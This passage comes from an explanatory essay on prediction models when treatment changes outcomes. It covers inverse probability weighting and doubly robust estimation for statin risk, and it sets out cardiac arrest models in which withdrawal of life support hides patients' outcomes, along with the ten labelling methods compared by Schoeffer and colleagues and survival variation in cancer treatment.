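P(Yₜ = 1 | x) = E[ P(Y = 1 | T = t, w) | x ]

Here, E means the average over all people with features x. In the example, untreated men with normal cholesterol have a 10% risk, and untreated men with high cholesterol have a 20% risk. Of all 1,000 men, 60% have normal cholesterol and 40% have high cholesterol, so the average is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

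Inverse probability weighting changes how much each person counts without changing the outcomes. Each untreated man gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a man like him went untreated. Men with high cholesterol had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated man in that group counts as five, representing himself and four treated men.

| Cholesterol | Untreated men | Chance of no treatment | Weight | Men after weighting | Heart attacks after weighting |
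|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 480 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 600 | 60 |
| High | 80 | 0.2 | 5 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 560 | | | 1,000 | 140 |

The weighted risk is 140 out of 1,000, again 14%. The developer can train any standard model on the weighted data using only x, because the weights already account for cholesterol.

With real data, developers have to estimate the risks and the weights with models that may be wrong. Doubly robust estimation uses both and gives the correct answer in large samples if either one is right. It starts with the outcome model's prediction for everyone, then adds the weighted prediction errors of the people who received treatment t. Writing m(w) for the predicted risk and e(w) for the estimated chance of receiving treatment t, each person contributes

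m(w) + [1 if T = t, otherwise 0] × (Y − m(w)) / e(w)

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. Suppose the outcome model is poor and predicts 12% for every man. Among the 480 untreated men with normal cholesterol it expects 57.6 heart attacks, 9.6 too many, which the weight of 1.25 turns into a correction of −12. Among the 80 with high cholesterol it expects 9.6, which is 6.4 too few, and the weight of 5 turns this into +32. The net correction is 20 heart attacks per 1,000 men, and 12% becomes 14%.

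If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors in each row are zero, so the weights don't affect the estimate. If both are wrong (12% for everyone and equal weights), the estimate is 11.4%, the same as if the developer had dropped the treated men. No version of the method helps if w lacks an important variable. If nobody had recorded cholesterol, both models could fit the data perfectly and the estimate would still be 11.4%.

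### People who start treatment later

The men in the example either took statins throughout or never did. In practice a person may start in year three or year eight, so "untreated" could mean no statins today or no statins for the whole ten years. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues argue in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (2018) that a doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs to know the patient's risk if they take no statins for the whole ten years. Models built like QRISK3 give at best the risk for someone who takes no statins today but may start later.

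Restricting the data to people who never started statins would overrepresent healthy people, because those whose blood pressure or cholesterol stays good are less likely to get a prescription. Censoring people when they start statins, which means treating their outcome as unknown from then on, causes the same problem if starting depends on how their health has changed. Adding each year's cholesterol to the model doesn't work either, because nobody knows those future values when making the prediction. Adjusting for them would also remove part of the benefit of statins from the estimate, since statins work by lowering cholesterol.

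Researchers calculate the weights year by year. For each year, a model estimates the chance that an untreated person with a given history would stay off statins that year. The weight for staying untreated is 1 divided by the product of those chances. If someone has a 5% chance of starting statins each year, the chance of staying off them for ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and the weight is 1.7. If the yearly chance of starting is 30%, the chance of staying off them for ten years is 2.8% and the weight is 35. A few people with such large weights can dominate the result, so researchers usually use "stabilised" weights, which multiply each weight by the chance of the same treatment history given only the person's features at the start.

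Sperrin and colleagues applied this method to 2,974,812 British patients aged 25 to 84. Their weighted model, which also estimated the effect of statins, put 26.2% of patients above the 10% threshold, against 22.6% for a model that ignored later statin use. Later statin use may not explain the whole difference, because the weighted model also corrected for people leaving the database and the simpler model did not. The weighted model estimated that statins lowered the odds of heart disease or stroke by only about 10%, although trials suggest a risk reduction of about 25%. Some people had probably stopped taking their tablets, which the study did not model. Doctors may also have prescribed statins for reasons the weights did not account for.

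### Taking the drug's effect from trials

Xu and colleagues took the effect of statins from trials instead of estimating it from patient records. Their model lowers a person's rate of heart disease and stroke by 25% from the day of the first prescription, so its other weights describe risk without statins. This approach does not require a record of every reason for prescribing, but it assumes that statins work as well in ordinary patients, who may not take them regularly, as in trials.

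The correction was small. Among people aged 65, the average ten-year risk rose from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women. The share of men above the 10% threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1%, and the share of women from 33.5% to 34.8%. The correction was largest between the ages of 60 and 70, but many people of that age were above the threshold without it. Xu and colleagues concluded that it would make little difference to treatment decisions under the current guidelines. The effect would be even smaller with a lower starting risk or a less widely used drug, but a treatment that changed outcomes more than statins do could distort a model far more.

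Treatment effects borrowed from trials cause problems when doctors use the model again after treatment has begun. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used records of 4 million British people to estimate risk for an imaginary patient, Jane, who is 65 and has diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model put her ten-year risk at 17.7% with blood pressure tablets and 15.3% without. When they fixed the effect of the tablets at its value from trials, the risks became 12.8% with and 17.3% without.

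Jane starts the tablets and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. Her predicted risk is now 11.1%, because the model counts the tablets' effect twice, once for taking them and once for the lower blood pressure. If her blood pressure from before treatment is entered instead, her predicted risk on the tablets is 13.0% at both visits. For people who might combine several drugs with changes in diet and exercise, the 2026 study uses an ordinary model for the first visit and a separate causal model for every change after that.

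The main test of these models assumed that the borrowed treatment effects were correct. Sperrin and colleagues also ran a check without that assumption, censoring people who changed treatment and weighting the rest. The combined model appeared miscalibrated, but a few people had such extreme weights that the effective sample size was only a small fraction of the 4 million records. When the researchers tried to recover the treatment effects under the same assumptions as the check, the effects came out reversed, and they suspect that unmeasured confounding remained. The problem may therefore be in the check rather than the model, but it shows how hard the check's conditions are to meet, even with common drugs and millions of patients.

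### Scoring a model under treatment that people did not receive

A model of untreated risk can look worse than it is when researchers test it on ordinary records, because some of the people in those records took the drug. Boyer and colleagues simulated data in which about half of the people received a treatment, then compared an ordinary model with a weighted one designed to predict outcomes without it. The ordinary model had the smaller average squared error against the recorded outcomes (2.9 versus 5.5), so a developer who relied on this usual test would have chosen it. But the weighted model was better at predicting the outcomes that everyone would have had without treatment, with an error of 1.0 versus 3.6.

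The remedy is to apply the same methods to the test data. For prediction error, researchers weight each untreated person's squared error by 1 divided by that person's chance of being untreated. For calibration, they group people by predicted risk and compare each prediction with the weighted share who had the outcome. For the AUC, which compares pairs of people, they weight each pair by the product of the two people's weights. In the earlier example, a pair with one man of each cholesterol level would count 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 times. Outcome modelling can replace the weights in all three measures, and Boyer and colleagues also derive a doubly robust version for prediction error. These estimates are valid even if the model under test is badly built, but they need the same three conditions as before.

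Boyer and colleagues then used data from MESA, an American study of heart disease that recruited 6,814 people aged 45 to 84 between 2000 and 2002. They selected 4,149 who had no heart disease, had not taken statins and had cholesterol levels at which guidelines would consider statins. Over ten years, 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. The researchers trained two models on half of the data, using the same few predictors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. One model ignored statin use, and the other censored people when they started statins and weighted those who remained. The researchers calculated the weights from many more factors, including depression, family history, calcium in the arteries and income-related measures such as health insurance.

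| How the researchers scored the models | Error, ordinary | Error, weighted | AUC, ordinary | AUC, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Without statins, outcome modelling | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Without statins, weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Without statins, doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The weighted model does better than the ordinary model on every estimate of performance without statins, though slightly worse on the recorded outcomes. It is also better calibrated, while the ordinary model generally underestimates untreated risk. But most of the differences between the two models are small compared with their statistical uncertainty. The three methods should agree if their supporting models are right, yet their estimates of the ordinary model's error range from 0.086 to 0.109. Boyer and colleagues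 conclude that at least one of these supporting models is probably wrong.

Both error and AUC are higher without statins (the paper's text describes the AUC as falling, but its results table has it rising). The error can rise even when the model ranks people better, which is what AUC measures. Even a perfect model has an average squared error of p × (1 − p) among people with a risk of p, so the error tends to grow as heart attacks become more common.

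Randomised trials make it easier to score a prognostic model, because the control group shows what happens without the treatment. Using only that group discards the treated group's data, but simply adding those data biases the result, because treatment changed who had the outcome. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes using the control group to estimate each person's chance of the outcome without treatment, then using those estimates to reweight the treated group.

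A good score still does not show that the causal assumptions hold. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines models that researchers train on patients from before a new treatment arrived, then use to predict how later patients would have done on the old one. If the assumptions hold, such a model should be well calibrated overall. Poor calibration is therefore a warning that they may not hold, but the AUC is not necessarily informative about them.

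### Why life support is harder than statins

People on statins still provide information about their untreated risk. If 15% of a group have heart attacks on a drug that cuts risk by a quarter, about 20% would have had them without it. This kind of calculation doesn't work after withdrawal of life support, because nearly all the patients die, whether their chance of recovery had been 1% or 50%. There is also no randomised trial to provide an estimate of the treatment effect. Estimates of recovery under continued treatment therefore depend on the patients whose treatment continued, and on the three conditions.

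Positivity only has to hold for the treatment of interest. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) notes that young, healthy people have virtually no chance of being prescribed statins. This rules out estimating what would happen if all of them took the drug, but it doesn't prevent estimating their untreated risk. Life support is more difficult because developers need patients whose treatment continued, and doctors almost always withdraw it from those with the worst findings. If doctors continue treatment for one in 100 patients of some type, that patient gets a weight of 100, and the estimate for the whole type is either 0% or 100%, depending on that patient's outcome. If they continue it for none, there is no patient to weight. An outcome model can still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from patients who were less ill.

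One way around this problem, considered in *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects*, is to shift each person's chance of receiving treatment instead of setting everyone's treatment to the same value. For life support, a researcher could ask how many more patients would recover if the odds of continuing treatment doubled. Patients with a 20% chance of continuing would then have a 33% chance. Patients with no chance would still have none, so the answer does not depend on guesses about how they would fare if treatment continued. The estimate could help a hospital set policy, but it does not predict what would happen to one patient if treatment continued, which is what a family wants to know.

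Unmeasured confounding is also more serious. A nurse may notice that a patient grimaces or seems to follow a voice, and the doctors may then wait another day. If nobody records this, weighting and outcome modelling have the same weakness as the matching in the head injury study, and make recovery look too likely. A family's wishes can have the same effect if the family agrees to withdrawal because the patient was already frail in ways the records omit. Wishes unrelated to the patient's prospects, such as religious ones, can help, because doctors then continue treating some patients whose treatment they would otherwise have withdrawn.

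Consistency is also doubtful, because "continued treatment" can mean full intensive care or a ventilator left running while doctors decline to start dialysis or treat a new infection. Outcomes may be quite different under each. A developer who applied weighting to cardiac arrest records would also have to update the weights daily, as new examinations and scans changed doctors' minds, and many hospitals do not store those results in usable form.

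### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When the conditions fail, researchers can still report the range of answers that the data allow. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a general method for outcomes that are visible only after certain decisions. Their application is bank lending in Australia, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it grants them a loan and they accept it. Patients whose life support continues correspond to the people who took out loans. In the notation used here, the central equation is

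P(Y₁ = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1, x) + P(T = 0 | x) × δ(x)

where δ(x) is the recovery rate that the withdrawn patients would have had with continued treatment, minus the rate among the continued patients. Assuming no unmeasured confounding given x amounts to setting δ to zero. With no assumption at all, the withdrawn patients' rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher examines the possibilities in between by choosing different limits on how much the two groups might differ and calculating the result for each. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical findings, doctors withdrew treatment from 80 and continued it for 20, of whom 5 (25%) recovered.

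| Assumed chance of recovery for the 80, compared with the 20 | Their recovery rate | Recovery if treatment continued for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0–100% | 5–85% |
| No higher | 0–25% | 5–25% |
| Between a fifth and a half as high | 5–12.5% | 9–15% |
| The same | 25% | 25% |

Doctors and researchers cannot tell from the data which row is right, so they have to argue for one from other evidence, such as patients in countries where withdrawal is rare. Suppose a hospital would discuss withdrawal when the chance of recovery is below 10%. The question is then whether the 80 patients would have recovered at least a quarter as often as the 20, which would make the true figure at least 10%. Rambachan and colleagues call such a tipping point a "breakdown" level, and they use one to test whether a credit score is more accurate for richer applicants. Their method also gives bounds on a model's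 error and false positive rate, so a developer can report the range of accuracy a model might have as well as its apparent accuracy.

Comparing doctors who make different decisions can narrow the range without any guess about the patients. Suppose two doctors alternate weeks on duty and see similar patients. One withdraws treatment from 80 of 100 patients and 5 recover, so between 5% and 85% would recover if treatment were continued for all. The other withdraws it from 40 of 100 and 12 recover, which gives a range of 12% to 52%. If the two groups of patients have the same prospects, the true figure must lie in both ranges, and so between 12% and 52%. This works only if the doctors affect recovery solely through the decision to continue or withdraw treatment. A doctor who withdraws less often may also treat infections sooner, and then the ranges describe two different kinds of care. If both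 doctors always withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, the range for those patients remains 0% to 100%.

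## Cardiac arrest models: ten ways to fill in the missing outcome

Bounds show how much a hospital does not know, but a developer training a model must still decide how to handle each patient whose doctors withdrew life support. Developers usually record these patients as having failed to recover. Cardiac arrest researchers have tested several alternatives, mostly on patients from the Pittsburgh centre whose deaths the expert panel reviewed.

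### Censoring patients at withdrawal

Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,254 comatose patients in Pittsburgh and Alabama, 29% of whom woke. They built two models to predict awakening from information available soon after arrival, including EEG recordings. The models differed in how they handled patients whose doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The first, a logistic regression, counted these patients as having failed to wake. The second, a Cox model, censored them, treating their outcome as unknown from the moment of withdrawal.

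A Cox model predicts how soon something happens. At each moment it considers only the patients who could still have the event, here those who are still in a coma and still receiving treatment. It estimates how each finding raises or lowers their rate of waking:

rate of waking at time t = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate that changes with the time since the arrest, the x's are the patient's findings and the b's are their weights. A finding that doubles the rate doubles it at every moment. If doctors withdraw a patient's life support on the third day, the patient contributes three days without waking and then leaves the calculation, whereas in logistic regression the patient would be recorded only as never having woken.

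The Cox model had an AUC of 0.93 on Pittsburgh patients kept out of training and 0.83 on patients in Alabama. In SCCM's *April Journal Club* (2023), a webcast by the Society of Critical Care Medicine, Elmer said that the logistic model also reached 0.93 and that the two models' accuracy curves were strikingly similar. However, the logistic model's predictions were more pessimistic relative to the Cox model's for patients with a higher probability of withdrawal, as estimated by a third model.

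The study can't support Elmer's estimate that the difference was a few percent, which he thought could mean thousands of lives across the United States. A Cox model's output is not a probability of waking, so the researchers first rescaled and centred both sets of predictions. Centring normally gives the two sets the same average, so if one is lower for some patients, it has to be higher for others. The logistic model predicted better outcomes than the Cox model for patients at low risk of withdrawal. The comparison therefore shows a pattern that fits a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it doesn't show how far the logistic predictions were below the truth.

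According to *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard*, standard censoring methods assume that the time of censoring provides no further information about the patient's future. Doctors withdraw life support because they expect a bad outcome, so the assumption holds only if the findings in the model account for everything that led them to expect it.

Suppose 100 comatose patients arrive with the same recorded findings. Ten wake on the second day. On the third day, doctors withdraw life support from 45 of the other 90. Of the 45 whose treatment continues, 15 wake later and 30 die without waking. If the developer counts the withdrawn patients as failures, the estimated chance of waking is 25%. Censoring them gives 40%, because the method assumes that 15 of them would also have woken, the same proportion as among the patients whose treatment continued.

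If doctors chose the 45 at random, 40% is right. But they may have chosen patients who did not react at all when nurses moved them, a sign nobody recorded. If only 3 of the 45 would have woken, the true figure is 28%, and the usual method comes much closer to it than the correction does. Elmer conceded in the webcast that complete censoring is an extreme approach, because doctors base withdrawal on a large amount of information. He also worried that patients who look very sick may receive less attentive care from the start, such as shorter visits from the medical team, which censoring at withdrawal cannot correct.

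### Withdrawal as one of three competing events

*Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (Shen, Elmer and Chen, 2023) separates three events: awakening, withdrawal of life support and death from other causes. These are competing events, meaning that whichever comes first prevents researchers from observing the others. The paper counts deaths from other causes separately from withdrawals because those deaths are the true outcome under continued treatment. Of the 922 patients in the study, 271 (29%) woke, 432 (47%) had life support withdrawn because of a poor neurological prognosis, 189 (20%) died of other causes and 30 (3%) were still in a coma when data collection ended.

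For each patient, the models estimated the probability that each event would come first by any given time. They used 43 facts recorded on admission and up to 12 hours of EEG data, and they could update the estimates every hour. But a forecast of withdrawal is a forecast of what doctors will do, which is no help to a doctor deciding what to do. Shen and colleagues therefore converted the estimates into a probability of awakening given that withdrawal never happens:

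P(wakes, given no withdrawal) = F(wakes) / [F(wakes) + F(dies of other causes)]

Each F is the probability that the event eventually comes first. For a prediction of awakening within 48 hours, for example, the top line includes only awakenings within that time.

In the example of 100 patients, this gives 25 / (25 + 30), or 45%. That is higher than the 40% from censoring, and it would be too high even if doctors had chosen the 45 patients at random. The formula in effect gives the patients whose treatment doctors withdrew the same prospects as everyone whose treatment continued, including the ten who woke on the second day, although all 45 were still in a coma on the third day.

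Conditioning on no withdrawal means looking only at patients whose treatment doctors never withdrew. Preventing withdrawal would mean continuing to treat the others too, and their prospects may be worse. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) sets out the mathematics of this kind of distinction, using the example of a trial in men with prostate cancer, some of whom die of heart disease first. It distinguishes three quantities: the risk of dying of prostate cancer when heart deaths still occur, the risk if heart deaths were eliminated, and the rate of cancer death among men who have not yet died of heart disease. The risk under continued treatment is like the second, with withdrawal as the eliminated event, except that a hospital can decide not to withdraw life support, while nobody can eliminate heart deaths.

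Shen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which their formula fails: doctors withdraw life support from every patient who would die anyway, and from nobody else. All the remaining patients wake, so the formula gives every patient a 100% chance of waking, including those who have none. The researchers also found the conditional probability hard to explain to clinicians, who could not easily tell whether conditioning should raise or lower the chance of waking. The formula can't lower that chance, because it divides the original probability by a number no greater than 1.

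They sketch an alternative:

P(wakes if treatment continues) = F(wakes) + α × F(withdrawal)

Here α is the share of withdrawn patients who would have woken. In the example, the result ranges from 25% if α is 0 to 70% if α is 1, and an α of 3 in 45 gives the true 28%. The data contain no information about α, so the researchers tried five values between 0 and 1. They also used the same α for every patient, which is unlikely to be right, since withdrawn patients with better findings would presumably have woken more often.

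The researchers tested the first formula only on patients who had woken or died of other causes, which they acknowledge could bias the result. A statistical method from 1999 had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92, at least as high as those of two neural networks. Modelling withdrawal as a separate event seemed to help. When the researchers censored the withdrawn patients instead, the AUC of the better neural network fell from about 0.89 to about 0.83 for predictions 48 hours ahead. The model may have ranked patients with known outcomes better because it had learned when doctors withdraw treatment. Whether it also made better predictions for the 432 withdrawn patients is unknown, because the test excluded them.

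### The ten methods

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* introduces the term label indeterminacy for cases where several ways of filling in unknown labels are defensible and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. To measure how much the choice matters, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer trained the same type of model ten times on one hospital's records, changing only how they handled the unknown outcomes.

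The researchers had data on 2,676 patients. For 1,026, they knew whether the patient had regained consciousness and left hospital alive under continued treatment. The outcome, or label, was unknown for the other 1,650. The researchers attribute these missing outcomes to withdrawal of treatment, though some of the patients probably died from organ failure or another arrest. Three members of the panel had estimated the chance of recovery under continued treatment for 1,428 of the 1,650. The model was a random forest, which sorts patients using many sets of yes-or-no questions and averages the labels of similar patients.

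Four of the methods use only the hospital's records:

- **Known cases only.** The developer leaves out the 1,650 patients. This is unbiased only if their labels are missing at random, but these patients were clearly sicker.
- **Known cases, weighted.** The developer gives more weight to known patients who resemble those with unknown outcomes. Weighting needs positivity and no unmeasured confounding, and Schoeffer and colleagues report that their data meet neither condition. Some patients had practically no chance of continued treatment, and doctors took account of things the data lacked, such as what families told them.
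- **Count as failures.** Every unknown outcome becomes a failure to recover. This assumes that doctors were always right to withdraw treatment, which is an odd assumption to make when the purpose of the model is to improve on their decisions.
- **Nearest neighbour.** Each patient gets the outcome of the most similar known patient. This assumes that a similar enough patient exists, and that the measure of similarity captures what matters for recovery.

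The other six use the experts' estimates:

- **All opinions.** Each patient enters the data three times, once with each expert's estimate, and each copy counts as a third of a patient. This assumes that all opinions deserve equal weight, even if they contradict each other.
- **Average opinion.** The label is the mean of the three estimates. If two experts see no chance and the third sees 25%, the label is about 8%, which none of them believes.
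- **Most optimistic opinion.** The highest estimate becomes the label, on the assumption that the optimist is right and the others are too gloomy.
- **Agreement only.** The developer keeps a patient only if all three experts are on the same side of 1%, and uses the highest estimate. This assumes that experts who agree are correct and that cases of disagreement contain nothing useful.
- **Agreement on a poor outlook.** The developer keeps a patient only if all three estimates are at most 1%. For everyone else, the model has to rely on patients with known outcomes.
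- **Agreement on a poor outlook, weighted.** This adds weighting to the previous method. The experts' labels supply data on patients whose treatment doctors never continue, which repairs the failure of positivity if the experts are right.

The table includes the label each method would give an invented patient whose chance of recovery the three experts put at 1%, 5% and 25%. The last column is the share of patients with unknown outcomes whose chance of recovery the trained model estimated at 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when they discuss withdrawing life support.

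| Method | Label for the invented patient | AUC on known cases | Given at most a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases only | Left out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Known cases, weighted | Left out | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Count as failures | 0% | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0% or 100% | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| All opinions | 1%, 5% and 25% | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Average opinion | 10.3% | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Most optimistic opinion | 25% | 0.926 | 0.6% |
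| Agreement only | Left out | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Agreement on a poor outlook | Left out | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| Agreement on a poor outlook, weighted | Left out | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The AUC is nearly the same in every row, but a doctor following the 1% threshold would consider withdrawal for more than half of these patients with one model and for fewer than one in a hundred with another.

Some of this spread comes from rounding. The experts chose ranges, such as "above 0 and up to 1%", and the researchers used the top of each range as the label. If three experts all choose that range, the label is exactly 1%. If one of them chooses the next range up, the average becomes 2.3%. The random forest averages over similar patients, so a few higher labels are enough to lift a prediction above 1%. This may explain why the model trained on average opinions put only 6.9% of patients at or below 1%, although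 the panel had unanimously put more than a third of its cases there.

Larger disagreements depend less on rounding. For 323 patients (19.6% of those with unknown outcomes), at least one model predicted a recovery chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the model trained on the most optimistic opinions predicted a chance of over 70%, while the nearest-neighbour model predicted under 5%. For another, the two models disagreed just as strongly in the opposite direction.

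The 323 figure depends heavily on two of the methods. In 202 cases, the model that counted unknown outcomes as failures predicted at most a 1% chance of recovery while the nearest-neighbour model predicted more than 10%, and in 40 of those the nearest-neighbour model predicted more than 50%. Few researchers would defend nearest neighbour here, since it can turn a death after withdrawal into a certain recovery. Without those two methods, the largest disagreement is between the method based on agreement on a poor outlook and the one based on the most optimistic opinion, which differ this much for 61 patients. The three methods that use all the panel's cases never differed this much from one another. A developer who fully trusted the panel would therefore face a smaller problem than the 323 figure implies, but would still have to justify that trust.

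### Why the test data cannot pick a winner

The best and worst AUCs differ by 0.006, which is too little to choose a method by. Each is an average over five rounds of testing, and a single model's AUC typically varied by 0.014 to 0.024 from round to round.

The ten methods differ mainly in what they assume about the 1,650 patients with unknown outcomes, but the test includes only patients with known outcomes. Two models that made identical predictions for the known patients would score the same even if they made opposite predictions for everyone else. A bigger test with the same kinds of patients would not help. To include the others, a researcher would first have to label them, and if the labels came from one of the ten methods, the test would tend to favour the model trained with that method.

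The disagreement is also greater than the ordinary variation between models. Schoeffer and colleagues found that the ten models' predictions differed much less for patients with known outcomes than for patients whose outcomes were missing.

Developers often recalibrate a model whose predicted percentages are wrong. If 10% of patients recover in a group for which the model predicted 5%, they adjust the prediction to 10%. For patients with unknown outcomes, developers have no recovery rate to adjust to. They could use the rate from patients with known outcomes and similar predictions, but that assumes the two groups have the same prospects, which is the point in dispute.

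Recalibration also normally leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it would not normally reconcile the ten models' different rankings. Seventy-four patients ranked in the bottom third for chance of recovery under one model and in the top third under another.

### What a second score reveals

AUC measures only ranking, so the methods could differ in ways it doesn't capture. In their 2026 study, Shen and colleagues reran the ten methods on their 2,497 patients, using a smaller set of early findings. They added the Brier score, the average squared error that Boyer and colleagues used for their statin models (lower is better). For patients with unknown outcomes, they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the mean of the experts' estimates. The table gives results for six of the methods with XGBoost, a model that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting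 the errors of those before it.

| Method | AUC, known cases | Brier score, known cases | Gap from experts, unknown cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 40.5 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.871 | 0.118 | 37.6 points |
| Agreement on a poor outlook | 0.880 | 0.134 | 24.2 points |
| Most optimistic opinion | 0.881 | 0.160 | 19.3 points |
| Average opinion | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16.4 points |
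| Count as failures | 0.873 | 0.193 | 14.0 points |

The Brier score on the known cases does differ between methods, but a developer who relied on it would choose nearest neighbour or known cases only, the two methods whose predictions for the unknown cases were furthest from the experts' estimates. Most of those estimates were close to zero, so a gap of about 40 points means that the models gave these patients a high chance of recovery on average.

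The example of 100 patients shows that a correct prediction for all patients can have a worse Brier score on those whose outcomes are known. Of the 55 patients whose treatment continued, 25 woke. A model trained only on them predicts 45%, which gives the best possible Brier score for those patients, 0.248. If only 3 of the 45 patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have woken had it continued, the total is 28 of the 100. The right prediction for a new patient is then 28%, because doctors have not yet decided whether to continue treatment. On the 55 known cases, that prediction scores 0.278, which is worse.

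Agreement with the experts is no better as a way to choose. For all three types of model the researchers tried, the version trained with every unknown outcome counted as a failure came closer to the experts' average estimates than the version trained on those averages. Most of the experts' estimates were so low that a model could improve its score by predicting very little chance of recovery for everyone.

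Shen and colleagues took this further with a neural network that had an adjustable penalty for departing from the experts' estimates. At the strongest setting, the average gap fell to 5.3 points and the AUC on known cases was 0.884, as good as before, but the Brier score worsened from 0.116 to 0.407. Giving every known patient the same 68% chance, their actual recovery rate, would have scored 0.218. The network had lowered its predictions for patients who recovered, and also for those whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance. The researchers think developers have to choose the balance between the two scores openly, and they do not claim that the experts' estimates are the truth.

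### Predicting something else, or finding better labels

Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that better ways of estimating the missing labels do not solve the underlying problem. They want developers to predict something that has a knowable answer and still helps the doctor. For example, a system could report how experts judged similar patients, or whether they agreed. It could also report how much the prediction changes with the labelling method, and recommend a second opinion when it changes a lot.

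This proposal is attractive because researchers can test the system by keeping some of the panel's ratings out of training and checking whether the model predicts them. But a family wants to know whether their relative could recover, not what a panel would think. A doctor who hears that experts gave similar patients a 2% chance of recovery will probably treat that as the patient's actual chance, so any bias in the experts' judgment will still affect the decision. Schoeffer and colleagues recognise this danger and say that developers must make clear to users what the system predicts and how that differs from what they want to know. An explanation probably would not be enough at the bedside, where the doctor has to judge whether the patient could recover and has no better number.

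The labels may also be worth improving. Some of the ten methods are more defensible than others, and Schoeffer and colleagues list assumptions that their own data violate. All ten rely on a single hospital's patients, with or without the panel's opinions. Evidence from elsewhere can settle some of the labels, as the Korean and Italian controls largely did for patients who met two European criteria. Hospitals can also reduce unknown labels in future data by waiting longer before they withdraw treatment, since some patients will wake in the meantime. Elmer, an author of all four cardiac arrest modelling studies described here, argued in the 2023 webcast against giving up on observational data.

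For patients with an indeterminate prognosis, no outside evidence yet establishes the correct label, and applying another labelling method to the same records would not establish it either. The argument for predicting something other than recovery is strongest for these patients and much weaker for those with several reliable signs of severe brain injury. A developer could reasonably predict recovery for patients with those signs and, for patients with an indeterminate prognosis, report how much the predictions vary across labelling methods.

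A patient's true chance could still lie outside that spread. All ten models learned from the same 1,026 known outcomes and lacked the same bedside information, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. A patient with predictions between 1% and 12% might have a true chance of 20%, or none. Schoeffer and colleagues ask developers to report every labelling method they considered, why they used it and the assumptions it needs. With that information, a doctor could at least see whether the 12% came from a panel of specialists or from the outcome of one patient who looked similar.

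## Cancer: survival predictions and the choice of whom to treat

Hospital records usually show when doctors withdrew life support after a cardiac arrest, so researchers can count the patients whose outcome with continued treatment is uncertain. Decisions to limit cancer treatment are harder to find in the data. If a doctor judges a patient too frail for chemotherapy and the patient dies months later, the death looks like any other death from cancer.

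### Survival in places that treat more patients

Acute myeloid leukaemia is a fast-growing blood cancer, most common in older people. Intensive chemotherapy can bring remission, but its side effects can kill, so doctors consider many older patients unfit for it. *Attitude towards remission induction for elderly patients with acute myeloid leukemia* (2006) compared Sweden's six health care regions, using data on 506 patients aged 70 to 79. The share of patients for whom doctors aimed at remission ranged from 36% to 76% between regions and correlated strongly with two-year survival, which ranged from 6% to 21%. Five-year survival in the general population of that age was similar across the regions, so differences in general health probably don't explain the correlation. Regions that treated a larger share of patients also had better survival among those who lived through the first month, a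 group that excludes people who were dying too quickly for treatment to matter.

A model trained on 75-year-olds in one region could therefore predict much lower survival than a model trained in another, even if the patients were equally ill. But the treatment rate probably does not explain the whole gap. Suppose the region that treated the fewest patients had the lowest survival, the region that treated the most had the highest, and every survivor had been treated. Survival among treated patients would then be 17% (6/36) in the first region and 28% (21/76) in the second. One would expect it to be lower in the second, because a region that treats more people presumably includes frailer ones. The second region may also have provided better care, or the difference may be partly chance, since the average region had only 84 patients.

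*Age and acute myeloid leukemia* (Juliusson, Antunovic and colleagues, 2009) extended the Swedish data to 2,767 patients of all ages. Early deaths were less common with intensive chemotherapy than with palliative care alone, although doctors withhold chemotherapy for fear that it will kill. This comparison is biased in favour of chemotherapy because doctors had chosen whom to treat. Some older patients who were in poor condition at the start became long-term survivors after intensive treatment, which is better evidence that doctors cannot reliably identify the patients for whom treatment is hopeless.

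Lung cancer treatment also varies between places. Jack, Gulliford and colleagues (2003), in *Geographical inequalities in lung cancer management and survival in South East England*, compared 26 health authorities using the records of 32,818 patients. The share who received any active treatment ranged from 15% to 42%, and one-year survival ranged from 11% to 34%. Differences between authorities remained after adjustment for the mix of patients.

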